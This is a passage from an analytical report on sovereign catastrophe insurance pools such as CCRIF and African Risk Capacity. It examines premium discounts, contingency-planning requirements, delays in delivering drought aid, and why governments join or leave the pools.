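Vivid Economics compared six ways donors could make sovereign insurance cheaper, and rated risk reduction as having only a small effect on premiums and direct subsidies as having a large one. The study also reviewed more than 130 disaster insurance schemes, most of them for farmers, and found no clear indication that existing schemes had introduced measures to reduce risk. This gives little support to the idea that a price on risk is enough to change how governments behave, although insurance may have prompted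 preventive action that the schemes did not record.

### Why members will not subsidise one another

A pool could charge better-prepared members less even though a good plan does not reduce the pool's claims. The less prepared members, often poorer countries with weaker administrations, would then pay part of the others' premiums.

Governments have been unwilling to subsidise each other even when the money would go to those at greatest risk. The World Bank found that countries value solidarity but want their premiums to reflect only their own risk and cover. A finance minister has to defend the premium every year, often without a payout to point to. Critics will ask whether the country is paying too much if it has gone several years without a payout while its neighbours have received millions. With risk-based pricing, the minister can answer that the premium reflects the country's own risk.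 The government can also see what its risk costs and compare insurance with reserves or credit.

CCRIF's members have even given up some savings on premiums to avoid paying for each other's disasters. When the pool expanded to Central America, Caribbean governments worried that a Central American disaster could use up their capital. CCRIF therefore kept the two regions' money in separate portfolios, which lost it some of the benefit of diversification. The World Bank had estimated that Central American countries would save 44 to 45 percent on premiums by insuring through CCRIF, compared with 41 percent in a pool of their own with joint reserves.

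Subsidies from low-risk to high-risk policyholders are easier to arrange within one country, where the government can impose them, than in a sovereign pool, whose members can leave. British insurers, for example, long charged households in safer areas slightly more so that those in flood-prone areas could afford cover.

The separation between members is not perfect. The World Bank acknowledges that a pool has to divide the cost of its shared capital by some formula, and that any formula could favour some members. Still, a discount for good planning would be an open subsidy, and governments would be much more likely to object to it.

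### What CCRIF's discounts rewarded

CCRIF has often charged less than its standard price, so it has had the money and flexibility to offer a preparedness discount, but it has not done so. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues found that it cut prices by about 30 percent in total in its first several years by lowering its premium multiple, the ratio of the premium to the annual expected loss. This ratio is about 1.6 in the invented example.

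CCRIF's board approved a 10 percent premium reduction in early 2008, according to Insurance Journal (2008). For 2009/10, governments could take another 10 percent reduction by buying more cover for the same premium, Insurance Journal (2009) reported. CCRIF also rewarded loyalty by halving the participation fee, a deposit that members pay on joining, for those with three continuous years of cover.

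Later discounts depended on the pool's results. For 2012/13 CCRIF returned 25 percent of the previous year's premium and encouraged governments to spend the savings on more cover or on resilience to disasters and climate change, according to the UN's disaster risk reduction office, UNDRR. This is the closest any of CCRIF's discounts came to rewarding precautions, but governments received the money without having to take any precautions first, and they were free to spend it on other things.

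CCRIF offered another 25 percent discount for 2013/14 because it had made no payouts in the previous year, as Insurance Journal's *CCRIF Countries Renew Catastrophe Insurance Policies for 2013/14* (2013) reported. A Caribbean government could not earn this discount through its own efforts, because it depended on whether any member had received a payout and governments had no control over the hurricanes that would have triggered one.

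CCRIF gave its largest general discount in 2015/16, taking 50 percent off hurricane and earthquake policies and 15 percent off rainfall policies. Insurance Journal (2015) attributed the discount to the pool's good financial performance. It followed a year in which CCRIF made four rainfall payouts totalling about US$3.4 million. In the invented example, a 50 percent discount would reduce the premium to US$2.5 million, which is less than the annual expected loss. A pool with enough reserves can afford that for a year, but not indefinitely.

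CCRIF has also used discounts to sell more insurance. In 2017/18 it gave governments 35 percent off any cover they added to their previous year's policy. In 2020/21, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Union paid for Caribbean members to receive either discounts of at least 26 percent or more cover. CCRIF itself took 5 percent off cyclone cover and 15 percent off the premium for additional cyclone and earthquake cover, according to GFDRR's *Expanding Financial Protection against disasters in the Caribbean*. Central American members could choose a 50 percent discount, more cover at no extra cost or a combination, according to Caribbean News Global's *CCRIF SPC to support Central America and the Dominican Republic COVID-19 response*.

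None of these discounts required a government to write a plan, train emergency staff or strengthen a building. CCRIF could have made the 2012 rebate conditional on such work without charging any member more than its normal premium. But members might have seen the rebate as their own money, since it came from premiums they had already paid.

### Schemes that do reward precautions

The US National Flood Insurance Program gives discounts for public precautions through its Community Rating System. Towns and counties can earn points for exceeding the programme's minimum requirements by informing residents about floods, mapping risks, tightening building rules, keeping flood-prone land open or buying out houses on it, and preparing flood warnings and emergency responses.

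Every 500 points brings another 5 percent off flood insurance premiums in the community, up to 45 percent at 4,500 points. With 2,500 points, the discount is 25 percent, so a household that would have paid US$1,000 pays US$750. In the early 2020s, about 1,500 of the more than 22,000 communities in the flood insurance programme took part in the discount scheme. They tended to be large and accounted for over two-thirds of the programme's policies.

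The people and businesses that hold policies get the discount, while the local government pays for much of the work. A mayor can tell voters that the town's flood warning system has reduced their bills, which may be enough of a reward. In a sovereign pool, by contrast, the government that prepared would also pay the premium.

Some of the points resemble a reward for having a good contingency plan. A flood warning can save lives and give people time to move their cars, but it does not keep water out of their houses, so it may reduce insurance claims only slightly. The programme recovers the cost of its discounts through higher rates for policyholders generally, which is the kind of cross-subsidy that members of sovereign pools reject. The federal government can do this because it runs the programme and sets the rates for the whole country.

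The damage that the discounts prevent is hard to measure because communities choose whether to join. A town with a capable planning department is more likely to join, and it might have suffered less flood damage anyway. But a town that floods often has more to gain from joining, which could make the system look less effective than it is. A convincing study therefore has to compare participants with similar communities outside the system, before and after the participants join, and in floods of similar severity. Even then, the effect of the discount would be hard to separate from that of a determined local official who wanted both the discount and better flood protection. A lower claims rate among participants also wouldn't show that the discount led them to take precautions, since some towns collect points for precautions they had already taken.

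Mexico penalized states that failed to insure assets that its disaster fund, FONDEN, had helped them rebuild. Under the rules that the World Bank described in 2017, FONDEN normally paid the full cost of rebuilding federal assets and half the cost for state and municipal ones, but it paid these states a smaller share the next time. For example, if a flood destroyed a rebuilt state bridge worth US$10 million, the state could ask for US$5 million if it had insured the bridge, but would get less if it had not.

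This penalty encouraged states to buy insurance, which is different from building stronger bridges or planning how to respond to the next flood. It also relied on states wanting federal money. Vivid Economics cites research that put FONDEN's benefits at 1.52 to 2.89 times its costs, but that estimate is for the whole fund, not the penalty alone. Mexico's Congress voted in 2020 to abolish the trust that held the fund's money.

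Like ARC, the Turkish Catastrophe Insurance Pool, founded in 1999, encourages preparedness by limiting who can buy insurance rather than by adjusting the premium. It sells earthquake insurance to homeowners and, according to the World Bank, refuses to cover buildings without valid construction and occupancy permits. This gives builders a reason to follow the construction code, since buyers may not want a home they cannot insure. The rule does more to prevent damage than ARC's, because a building that meets the code is less likely to collapse, while an Operations Plan only helps after the harvest has failed.

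The refusal works only if people want the insurance. Earthquake cover was compulsory for urban homes, yet in 2017 only about 30 percent of insurable homes had it. Many owners were evidently willing to go without a policy, and a builder selling to them had little to lose by ignoring the code. The rule also leaves families in illegal buildings without cover, although their homes may be the most likely to collapse. A permit is useful evidence of safety only if the officials who issue it have checked the building.

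## Did requiring plans improve the response to disasters?

ARC's requirement has produced plans, and the governments ARC paid in its early years mostly carried out the activities they had planned. But governments have often delivered the aid late, and almost all of ARC's predicted benefit came from faster aid. It is also unclear how much the requirement itself helped, because governments received training and money along with it.

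### The predicted benefit

Before ARC sold any insurance, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the African Risk Capacity Facility* (Clarke and Hill, 2012) estimated what poor families would gain if donors put US$1 million into ARC instead of ordinary emergency aid. The World Food Programme commissioned the study.

They assumed that ordinary aid reaches families seven to nine months after a failed harvest. Officials spend three or four months assessing needs, appeal to donors, wait about two months for an answer, and then deliver the aid. ARC would pay at harvest, so a government would not have to wait for donors. How much families benefited would depend on how the government used the time saved.

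| What the government does | Months from harvest to delivery | Share of aid reaching the poorest 40% | Extra benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on ordinary emergency aid, without ARC | 7–9 | 43% | – |
| Buys grain at once and distributes it after assessing needs | 4–5 | 50% | US$1.28 |
| Keeps the money until it has assessed needs, then buys food | 6–7 | 50% | −US$0.01 |
| Expands an existing welfare scheme | 3–4 | 56% | US$1.55 |
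| Runs a scheme that expands automatically, such as guaranteed public work | Can be immediate | 66% | US$1.90 |

In the estimate for expanding a welfare scheme, nearly all of the gain over ordinary aid comes from avoided losses. After ARC's costs, US$833,333 of the US$1 million is left for aid. At US$400 per household, that helps 2,083 households, of which 1,167 are among the poorest 40 percent. Each of these poorer households receives US$400 and avoids US$1,294 in losses because it gets help before it has to eat less or sell its animals. Their total benefit is US$1.98 million, compared with US$430,000 from ordinary aid. About US$1.51 million of the US$1.55 million difference is avoided losses, and the remaining US$40,000 or so is additional aid to poor households.

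The government has a contingency plan in all four ARC cases, including the one in which families gain nothing. Under the plan in that case, officials wait for the assessment before buying food, which uses up most of the time gained. If they handed out cash instead, it would arrive after four or five months and provide the same benefit as buying grain at once. So in this analysis, a plan was worth little unless it got aid to families several months sooner.

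The US$1,294 is a rough estimate. Most of it is based on research that found that the households worst hit by Ethiopia's 1980s famine had incomes 16 percent lower than others nine years later. Clarke and Hill also added the wrong figure for lost income. They used US$1,082, which is for a 15 percent discount rate, but the study's rate is 10 percent, which gives US$1,626. Correcting this would raise the total loss to about US$1,840 and make early aid look even more valuable. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes a household avoids nearly all of the losses if aid arrives five months after harvest, but none if it arrives after six or seven months. Real families lose their savings and animals more gradually.

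Clarke and Hill valued the insurance separately, by asking whether a country would do better if donors bought it ARC cover or gave it the same money every year as budget support. Insurance provides more money in a drought, but part of the premium pays for the insurer's costs. They used a simple model with a severe drought once in five years on average and a premium of 1.5 times the expected payout. In it, cover is worth about 30 percent more than budget support if payouts always coincide with droughts, but about 3 percent less if the correlation between payouts and droughts is only 50 percent. With nine years of data, they could not tell how well ARC's index would match actual need.

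The two estimates have different baselines, so they cannot be added together. Still, the insurance offered a modest gain that could turn into a loss, while earlier aid offered more than a dollar of extra benefit for every dollar spent. African Risk Capacity (2012) accepted this reasoning in its reply, which led to its 120-day limit for reaching households.

### Governments wrote plans and followed them, but slowly

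By 2017, 14 countries had contingency plans, according to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017). The consultancy Oxford Policy Management, which leads the e-Pact consortium, has evaluated ARC for the British government since 2015. Britain supplied some of ARC Ltd's capital, so it has a stake in the results, but it also has good reason to find out whether its money was well spent.

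This first evaluation combined case studies of Kenya, Malawi and Mauritania with a global review and a study of ARC as an organisation, for which the team interviewed 20 of ARC's staff and board members. The interviewees generally agreed that officials in member countries understood disaster planning and finance better after ARC's training, and some said that governments were making wider use of their plans. This is weak evidence, since they were partly judging their own work. The evaluators also found that ARC had only begun to build a monitoring and evaluation team in 2017, three years after it sold its first policies.

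African Risk Capacity (ARC) process audits compared how Senegal, Niger and Mauritania used their payouts for the 2014 drought with their Final Implementation Plans. ARC's *Lessons Learned* (2017) reported that the governments largely followed their plans for where they worked, how they chose recipients, what they provided and how they delivered it.

The governments did not keep to their timetables. Food distribution was especially late because Niger's treasury, like Senegal's, held on to the money. The auditors strongly advised against paying future money into national treasuries and suggested paying it into accounts held by the agencies that deliver the aid. ARC found that aid moved fastest where the money went directly to such an agency.

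African Risk Capacity gave several reasons for the delays:

- ARC's index had triggered payouts, but governments had not always declared a drought, which can be politically embarrassing. Without a declaration, some officials could not use emergency purchasing procedures.
- Markets often still have food in the first months after a bad harvest, so some finance officials did not see why the money was urgent.
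- Budget rules made it hard to move money to another ministry outside the normal budget cycle.

The technical working groups that write the plans can decide who should receive rice and who should deliver it, but they cannot make a finance ministry release the money. A plan that the finance ministry had helped write, and that specified a bank account and a deadline for the transfer, might have prevented some of the delay.

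ARC's rules helped officials argue for faster procedures in at least one case. ARC's secretariat wrote to a government about the importance of meeting the deadlines, and technical staff used the letter to make their case. This is some of the clearest evidence that an outside requirement changed what a government did. Officials who want to move faster can cite an insurer's deadline more easily than a plan that only their own department cares about.

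Changes in exchange rates, rather than poor administration, caused some departures from the plans. Governments budget in local currency, but ARC pays in US dollars. A government could shorten or shrink its activities if the dollar fell against its currency before the money arrived, and expand them or add others if the dollar rose.

The finding that governments largely followed their plans also depends on incomplete records. ARC had difficulty tracing money once it entered a country. Its coordinators worked in the capitals and relied on simple figures from field stations, with no explanation of why deliveries differed from the plan. Much of what ARC knew came from personal contacts. ARC later introduced a review halfway through each response so that it could help the government make corrections before the response ended.

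### Did help reach people in time?

According to African Risk Capacity, most of the activities that the 2014 payouts funded began earlier than traditional relief or at about the same time. Those that began at about the same time gave families none of the benefit from speed that Clarke and Hill predicted.

The next evaluation, carried out in 2021 and 2022, produced clearer results. The team used ARC's documents and financial data, interviews with ARC staff and government officials, and ARC-commissioned studies of individual payouts. Oxford Policy Management's *Value for money in sovereign drought insurance* summarised the results, rating nine aspects of ARC's work on drought. It rated both the training and the speed and reliability of payouts "good", but rated the contribution of planning and training to a timely response "poor".

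ARC aimed to pay within 30 days of a policy being triggered and did so in three of four cases. Yet none of the last four evaluated responses reached people within four months of the payout. The main delay therefore came after ARC had paid. Governments had often completed the early steps of their plans as expected, then failed to deliver the aid quickly.

A response that missed the four-month limit could still have prevented losses. In Clarke and Hill's model, if ARC pays at harvest, families avoid nearly all the losses when food arrives in the fifth month and none when it arrives in the eighth. The summary does not include delivery dates, so the four responses could have prevented nearly all of these losses, none of them, or any share in between.

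ARC's costs add to the loss when aid arrives late. In 2021 ARC Ltd budgeted US$4.1 million for its operations, or 14 percent of premiums, and its reinsurance cost an estimated US$17.8 million, or 81 percent of expected payouts. These figures imply premiums of about US$29 million and expected payouts of US$22 million, so premiums were 1.3 times expected payouts. Clarke and Hill assumed a ratio of 1.2 when they estimated the benefit of early aid. At 1.3, food aid that came as late as ordinary relief would give the poorest families about 5 cents less per dollar than ordinary relief, even with the better targeting they assumed. This calculation excludes the running costs of ARC's agency, budgeted at US$12.1 million in 2020.

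Governments also spent their payouts mainly on food aid, instead of on the welfare schemes that promised larger gains in speed and targeting, according to the updated cost-benefit analysis in *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber, 2020). Many governments had no such scheme to expand, and a contingency plan is a poor substitute for one. In 2012, Clarke and Hill found that three of the six countries where ARC was most likely to start had safety nets, none of which covered the whole country.

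There is less evidence on how the aid affected families. Oxford Policy Management found that in Côte d'Ivoire, Zimbabwe and Madagascar, it helped some households, but fewer than half, avoid harmful ways of coping, such as eating less or selling animals. The summary describes Senegal as an exception but gives no figure. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare these households with similar ones that went through the same drought without aid, because some families would have kept their animals anyway and others might have sold even more without help.

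Oxford Policy Management also rated ARC "poor" on reaching those most in need. The governments' plans included rules for choosing vulnerable people, but none had kept records detailed enough to show which groups received the aid. The rating therefore reflects missing evidence, and the aid may have reached the people who most needed it. In Senegal, for example, the records don't show whether the elaborate method for choosing households worked well or local leaders ignored it.

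### Two responses to the same drought

Senegal's 2019 drought is a rare case in which two organisations with similar insurance responded to the same event. ARC paid both the government and the Start Network, the group of charities with a matching policy. The government planned to give rice to almost 150,000 people in more than 18,600 households, according to *Management Response & Recommendations Action Plan*, a reply from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) to an evaluation of the response. It also planned extra food for young children and for pregnant and breastfeeding women.

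The Start Network gave people cash. In its own evaluation, *ARC Replica payout, Senegal 2020*, 86 percent of households said the money came early enough to help them prepare for the lean season, the months before the next harvest when food runs short. The evaluation also found that 85 percent were eating better or more food, and that the number of households with children who had to work fell by 13 percent.

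These results are encouraging, but they come from the organisation that provided the aid. People may also give favourable answers to a charity that has just paid them and might pay them again. The fall in child work could be partly seasonal, and checking this would require comparing it with the trend among similar families who received nothing.

The comparison is also of little help in judging whether planning works, because both the government and the Start Network had written plans. It could show whether charities deliver aid faster than ministries, or whether cash arrives sooner than rice, but even that would be hard to establish because the government and the network worked in different areas.

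Senegal is also unusual among ARC members. Oxford Policy Management singled out Senegal and Madagascar for having made more progress than most other members towards managing drought risk independently. Senegal's team had influence with ministers, ran simulations and set the terms of the country's cover itself.

African Risk Capacity (ARC) accepted the criticism of slow delivery. In its *Interim ARC Management Response/Action Plan* (2022), it agreed to help governments improve their drought responses, starting with a workshop for senior officials in early 2023. It would then support and monitor action plans in each country. If late transfers from treasuries remain the main obstacle, this help will probably matter more than another revision of the Operations Plans.

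A good plan for spending a payout also cannot help if the insurance fails to pay. Malawi had an approved plan and a policy when drought struck in 2016, but ARC's model greatly underestimated how many people were affected. Farmers had switched to a different variety of maize from the one in the model. ARC paid US$8.1 million only after a household survey and a correction to the model.

### How Caribbean governments used money without a prior plan

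CCRIF pays without requiring a spending plan, so its members' experience may suggest how governments use payouts when no plan is required. According to the World Bank's *Risk insurance builds climate and disaster resilience in Central America* (2022), CCRIF had made 54 payouts to 16 members by then, totalling about US$245 million. Governments spent the money on food, shelter, medicine, drinking water plants, building materials, roads, hospitals, schools, farming and government salaries.

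Most of these uses make sense after a hurricane. Even paying salaries, which would be hard to fit into ARC's standards, can keep nurses and police officers at work when tax revenue collapses. The list gives no sign that governments without a prior plan routinely waste their payouts, but it also doesn't show how quickly they spent the money or whether they spent it where it was most needed.

The World Bank says that CCRIF's payouts benefited more than 3.5 million people, or about US$70 each. ARC claimed in 2017 that its first US$34 million had supported responses for more than two million people, or about US$17 each. These figures can't be used to compare the two pools' efficiency, because a family that receives a month's rice and a driver who uses a repaired bridge can both count as beneficiaries. Neither total shows how these people would have fared without the insurance.

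Even with better records, CCRIF would not be a suitable control group for ARC. Hurricanes destroy roads and power lines in hours, while droughts reduce food supplies over months. Caribbean governments are also generally richer than ARC's members and face different administrative problems. If they spent their payouts faster, the reason could be the type of disaster or the quality of their ministries rather than the absence of a planning requirement.

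### Was it the requirement, the training or the government?

It is no easier to compare African countries that completed ARC's process with those that did not, because countries, like towns in the US flood discount scheme, choose whether to take part. e-Pact found that countries often took years to sign and ratify the treaty, complete the training and buy a policy. Those that finish are likely to have persistent officials, supportive ministers and fairly stable politics, all of which also help a government deliver food quickly.

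Comparing countries that finished ARC's planning process with those that didn't could overstate the benefit of plans if well-run governments are more likely to finish. For example, a well-run government might reach hungry families in 100 days with or without a plan, while a badly run one that never finishes the process might take 200 days either way. The comparison would show a 100-day difference that the plan didn't cause. It could instead understate the benefit if ARC attracts countries with frequent droughts and weak relief systems.

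Oxford Policy Management's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (2024) covered more countries than the earlier studies. It assessed how far ARC's training and payouts had improved aid to vulnerable households, using research carried out in 2023 and 2024 that focused on the 11 countries that received payouts between 2020 and 2023 (Oxford Policy Management, 2025). Comparing these countries can show why aid moved faster in some than in others, but not how they would have done without an approved plan, because every government that ARC insures must have one.

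A more informative study would compare a government's responses to similar droughts before and after it wrote its first plan. It would still have to account for other changes, such as the spread of mobile payments, which make it easier to send people cash. Researchers could also compare governments whose plans barely met ARC's standards with those whose plans barely failed. But ARC has few members, and a government can revise and resubmit a rejected plan, so there may never be enough cases for this comparison.

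Even a convincing improvement in disaster response would not show that requiring plans caused it, because ARC's members also get nine to twelve months of training, a risk model, expert comments on their plans and sometimes a large payout. In its *Evaluation of African Risk Capacity (ARC) Programme*, Britain's FCDO set out to test whether sharing risk is a cost-effective way to "incentivise contingency planning". Better plans would not be enough to show this, since training could produce them even if the insurance gave governments no incentive at all.

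The early figures suggest that training or outside support helped get plans written. By 2017, 14 countries had plans but only eight had ever bought drought cover from ARC, so at least six had planned without buying the insurance. Some may have wanted to keep the option of buying it later, and others may have lost interest or lacked the money for the premium. They may also have joined mainly for the free training and contact with other governments.

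The requirement probably had more influence after a payout, when ARC could hold a government to deadlines and ask for reports. Training alone would not have given officials the letter they used to speed up their finance ministry. To separate the effects of the requirement and the training, donors could offer the same training to two groups of similar countries and make a plan a condition of insurance for only one. ARC would have to waive its rule for the other group, and its board may not want to pay governments that have no plan for the money.

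## Why do governments join these pools, and why do some leave?

Governments have joined catastrophe pools after a disaster left them short of cash, or when a donor helped pay the premium. They have left because they couldn't pay the premium, or because they stopped trusting the insurance when it paid nothing after a disaster. ARC's planning requirement may have kept some governments out, but it doesn't explain why others left, because those governments had already met it.

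### Membership since the pools opened

CCRIF insured 16 governments in its first season, 2007–08. By 2019, only Bermuda had dropped its cover entirely, according to Martinez-Diaz and colleagues, and six governments had joined. Nicaragua joined in 2015. The British Virgin Islands, Montserrat and Sint Maarten bought cover for 2018–19, after Hurricanes Irma and Maria had devastated them. Panama joined in the same season and Guatemala a year later, bringing the number of insured governments to 21. CCRIF now has 23 member governments.

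This count doesn't show how little cover some members buy. CCRIF considers cover adequate if it equals about 25 percent of a government's exposure to earthquakes and hurricanes, and in 2019 most members were well below that. A finance minister who doubts the value of the insurance can buy less of it without leaving the pool.

ARC's membership has been much less stable. It insured four governments in 2014–15 and seven in 2015–16, but only three signed policies for 2018–19, though it had hoped to cover 30 countries by 2020. Meanwhile, the number of countries with a Certificate of Good Standing rose from five in 2014 to eleven in 2019. Eleven had already received one by May 2016, so this growth seems to have stopped at about the time buyers began to leave.

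ARC's pool has since recovered. ARC Ltd.'s *Integrated Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists 17 countries in the pool in one place and 14 in another, but even 14 is twice the earlier peak. Burkina Faso and Senegal, two of the three governments that had signed for 2018–19, were among those that rejoined in 2023, so they must have left in between.

The figures for later years are for premiums rather than the number of countries. According to *ARC Ltd. posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m* (Jain, 2026), ARC Ltd. wrote US$56.1 million of premiums in 2023 and US$48.6 million in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. The 2024 total was therefore about US$39 million. The fall from 2023 may look worse than it was, because some of the 2023 premiums were for policies lasting several years.

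### Price, poverty and past payouts

ARC's early policies were expensive. Kenya paid 30 cents per dollar of cover and Malawi paid about 16 cents. Both rates were higher than those CCRIF's Caribbean members paid in 2024/25, even for rainfall cover. One reason is that ARC's members typically insured against droughts expected once every four or five years.

ARC's members are also poorer than CCRIF's. Niger, which had a national income of US$360 per person in 2017, left the pool in 2016–17 because it could not afford the premium, although it still wanted the insurance. Insurance of all kinds is rare in Africa. Wilhelm and Chaillet (2026), in *Climate risk insurance in Africa*, estimate that insurance covered about half of climate-related losses in high-income countries in 2023, compared with 0.5 percent in Africa.

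Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, however. Burkina Faso and The Gambia are poorer than Kenya, but they kept buying after Kenya had left. Nor does a record of payouts explain who stayed:

| Government | ARC payouts by 2019 (US$ million) | Position in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | None | Had signed every year since it qualified |
| The Gambia | None | Had signed every year since it qualified |
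| Senegal | 16.5 | Had signed every year since it qualified |
| Mauritania | 8.7 | Policy had lapsed |
| Malawi | 8.1 | Had left |
| Niger | 3.3 | Had left |
| Kenya | None | Had left |
| Mali | None | Had left |

The Caribbean record is similar. By 2019, Jamaica, Grenada and the Cayman Islands had been CCRIF members for twelve seasons without a regular payout. Governments apparently tolerate years without a payout if they have not suffered the kind of disaster they thought their policy covered.

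Governments lose patience with a pool when they suffer a disaster and receive no payout. Two left the Pacific pool after this happened. In 2013, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Solomon Islands, but the modelled damage was too low to trigger a payout. Floods the next year cost the country about 9 percent of its GDP, but they came from a tropical depression, and its policy covered only cyclones. The government dropped its cover for the following season. Vanuatu left after Cyclone Hola brought no payout in 2018.

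CCRIF had the same problem with floods, because its cyclone policies covered only wind and storm surge. Members asked for rainfall insurance, and CCRIF began selling it in 2014. It also let governments insure against less severe cyclones. The lowest attachment point it allowed was originally a loss expected once in 20 years. After its first season, CCRIF lowered this to a loss expected once in 15 years. All 16 governments renewed, and six of them chose the new minimum. CCRIF later lowered the minimum again, to a loss expected once in 10 years.

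### Kenya pays US$18 million and receives nothing

Kenya was ARC's biggest customer and one of its main political supporters. In 2014–15 it paid US$9 million for US$30 million of drought cover, the most ARC would sell. It held a separate policy for each of its two rainy seasons. At that price, Kenya would have needed to receive the full US$30 million about once every three years and four months to recover its premiums.

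The rains were poor in parts of the country in both seasons, but the modelled cost of helping the people affected was too low to trigger either policy. For 2015–16 the government paid another US$9 million for the same amount of cover, but divided the cover into four policies, one for each rainy season in the arid areas and one for each in the semi-arid areas, so that a local drought would be more likely to trigger a payout. Another local drought followed, and the model estimated that it had affected 1.1 million people in the longer rainy season, but the modelled cost was again too low to trigger a payout.

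The Kenyan officials who had helped adapt the model were disappointed but knew that it had worked as designed. Senior politicians tended to think that it had miscalculated the drought's effects. Kenya then let its cover end, and its elections reportedly also contributed to the decision.

Kenya could have gone two years without a payout even if the model was sound. If each of its six policies had an independent 20 percent chance of paying, there was a 26 percent chance that none would. But a politician who has spent US$18 million and can see hungry people will find it hard to make that argument in public.

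In its ten-year review, ARC Ltd. includes Kenya among the countries paid in 2014. This appears to be a mistake, since its list of payouts by country has no entry for Kenya.

### Malawi and the wrong maize

Malawi paid US$4.7 million for US$30 million of cover in 2015–16. The season began with dry spells and high temperatures, and more rain fell towards the end. ARC's model at first showed a large number of people affected, but its final estimate was about 20,000, compared with the government's estimate of 6.7 million. Malawi received no payout and disputed the result.

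ARC found that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model was based on a variety that takes 120 to 140 days. The timing of the rain had been particularly bad for the faster-growing maize. Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated* quoted ARC's board chair, Lars Thunell, as saying the case showed a need to check national data more carefully. ARC corrected the assumption, issued an amended policy and paid US$8.1 million in January 2017, months after the drought.

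The maize variety was probably only part of the problem. A field investigation found that the drought had damaged both varieties and that unusually high temperatures had also reduced the harvest. ARC's model did not account for temperature. ARC later added temperature and the timing of dry spells, but did not publicly blame their absence for the failure. The cause affects who was at fault, because Malawi had accepted the crop data before buying the policy, whereas ARC was responsible for the model's design.

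e-Pact found that the dispute had also divided ARC's two boards, which disagreed about how to resolve it. Government officials concerned with development sit on the agency's board, while the insurance company's board consists of insurance and finance specialists who have to keep the company solvent.

The charity ActionAid and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, published reports criticising ARC and its drought insurance. ARC publicly attributed the model's error in Malawi to the maize varieties and to outdated information about farming practices. This explained the error but did not answer the more serious objection that the money arrived too late to help with the worst of the drought. According to e-Pact, ARC struggled to respond to bad publicity from charities.

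Malawi left the pool even though its payout was larger than its premium. It later returned and had received a second payout by July 2023.

### Elections and the burden of ARC's conditions

Elections can interrupt cover even when a government is satisfied with it. Mauritania's policy lapsed in 2018–19 during a change of government. Senegal signed a policy that year, but its spending priorities changed around the election and it had difficulty paying. Caribbean governments also face elections, but nearly all have kept renewing their policies. Elections probably threaten a policy most when few people outside the disaster agency understand or want it.

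ARC's conditions may discourage some governments from joining. In 2019, 33 countries had signed its treaty, 14 had contingency plans and three were buying insurance. The work of planning and adapting the model may have deterred some of the 19 countries without plans, but it cannot explain why at least 11 countries with plans had no insurance.

How governments did this work may have been a bigger obstacle than the work itself. The technical working groups usually asked the finance ministry for the premium only after they had written the plan. In Ghana, the finance ministry took little part in ARC's training, and the disaster agency had trouble persuading it to buy a policy. Senegal, by contrast, included senior finance officials in its team.

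Ghana also had less reason to buy ARC's drought insurance, since its last serious drought was in 1983. Mozambique qualified for insurance in 2014 but stayed out for years. One of its concerns was that ARC's planned cyclone insurance did not cover rain, although flooding had caused most of the US$2 billion in damage from Cyclone Idai in 2019. ARC Ltd. listed Mozambique's entry into the pool among its achievements of 2023, and African Risk Capacity later announced a payout of US$5.4 million to the country for a drought and Cyclone Chido. ARC sold its first flood policy to a government, Madagascar's, in January 2026, according to Artemis' *African Risk Capacity (ARC) writes first parametric flood insurance policy for Madagascar*.

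The number of insured countries recovered from three to at least 14 while ARC still required an approved plan, so the requirement was probably not the main obstacle. By then, ARC offered more products and donors were paying more of the premiums.

### How donors changed the incentive

Donors have supplied seed capital for the pools' reserves, such as the US$98 million that Britain and Germany have lent ARC Ltd. This makes insurance cheaper to provide, but a government still has to pay the whole premium from its own budget. Donors have also provided premium support, which covers part or all of the premium.

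Several members of CCRIF and the Pacific pool have paid premiums with money from the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poor countries. The Netherlands gave Sint Maarten a grant to cover its first two years in CCRIF. In the Pacific, Japan subsidised the pilot scheme, and four governments said afterwards that they could not have taken part without help.

A government may not join a pool even when it can borrow the money to do so. In June 2014 the World Bank approved a loan to pay Honduras's CCRIF membership fee and seven years of premiums. Honduras then had an economic crisis, needed a US$189 million programme from the International Monetary Fund and did not join. Borrowing for premiums is also questionable because, if no disaster triggers the policy, the government has to repay the debt without having gained any asset or income from it.

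ARC's founders decided not to subsidise premiums directly. They thought subsidies would make the scheme less sustainable, and there is a good argument for that view. A government that pays its own premium has to budget for it every year, so its ministries and parliament have to discuss the country's disaster risk. If the insurance is free, they may never have that discussion, and the government may leave when the subsidy ends. But by 2017 buyers were leaving, and ARC's staff and board members had come to see premium support as necessary for the pool's survival.

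In 2018 ARC and the African Development Bank launched a programme that would pay up to half of a government's premiums over five years. To qualify, a government needed a Certificate of Good Standing and had to commit to buying cover for all five years. The subsidy would shrink over time, and by the fifth year the government would pay the full price. It could pay its own share with cheap finance that the bank had already allocated to it, rather than with taxes.

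Nine governments expressed interest, but many had already committed their allocations up to 2019 elsewhere. Senegal, one of the nine, was not eligible for that finance. A separate fund for premium support, set up in 2021, also started slowly. Malte Marek of KfW, the German development bank, said in ARC Ltd.'s report that overly strict criteria had held the fund back until donors relaxed them in 2023. ARC Ltd. received US$15.5 million in premium subsidies that year, up from US$1.1 million in 2022.

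This equalled more than a quarter of the premiums that ARC Ltd. wrote in 2023, then its record year. ARC Ltd. said that donors and partners had enabled 14 countries to buy insurance. The recovery therefore shows that governments will take subsidised cover, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would pay for themselves.

### Why insure if aid is free?

A government has less reason to buy insurance if it expects foreign donors to help after a disaster. Suppose drought relief will cost US$30 million and donors would provide US$20 million. If insurance pays the government US$10 million, donors might cut their aid to US$10 million. The government would receive US$20 million either way, but it would have paid a premium. It would gain only by receiving some of the money earlier and having more control over it.

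Micronesia stayed out of the Pacific pool because it could get relief and reconstruction money from the United States under a treaty between the two countries. That money could be slow to arrive, so Micronesia was considering a credit line to cover the first weeks. Vanuatu also sought a US$10 million credit line from the World Bank after it left the pool.

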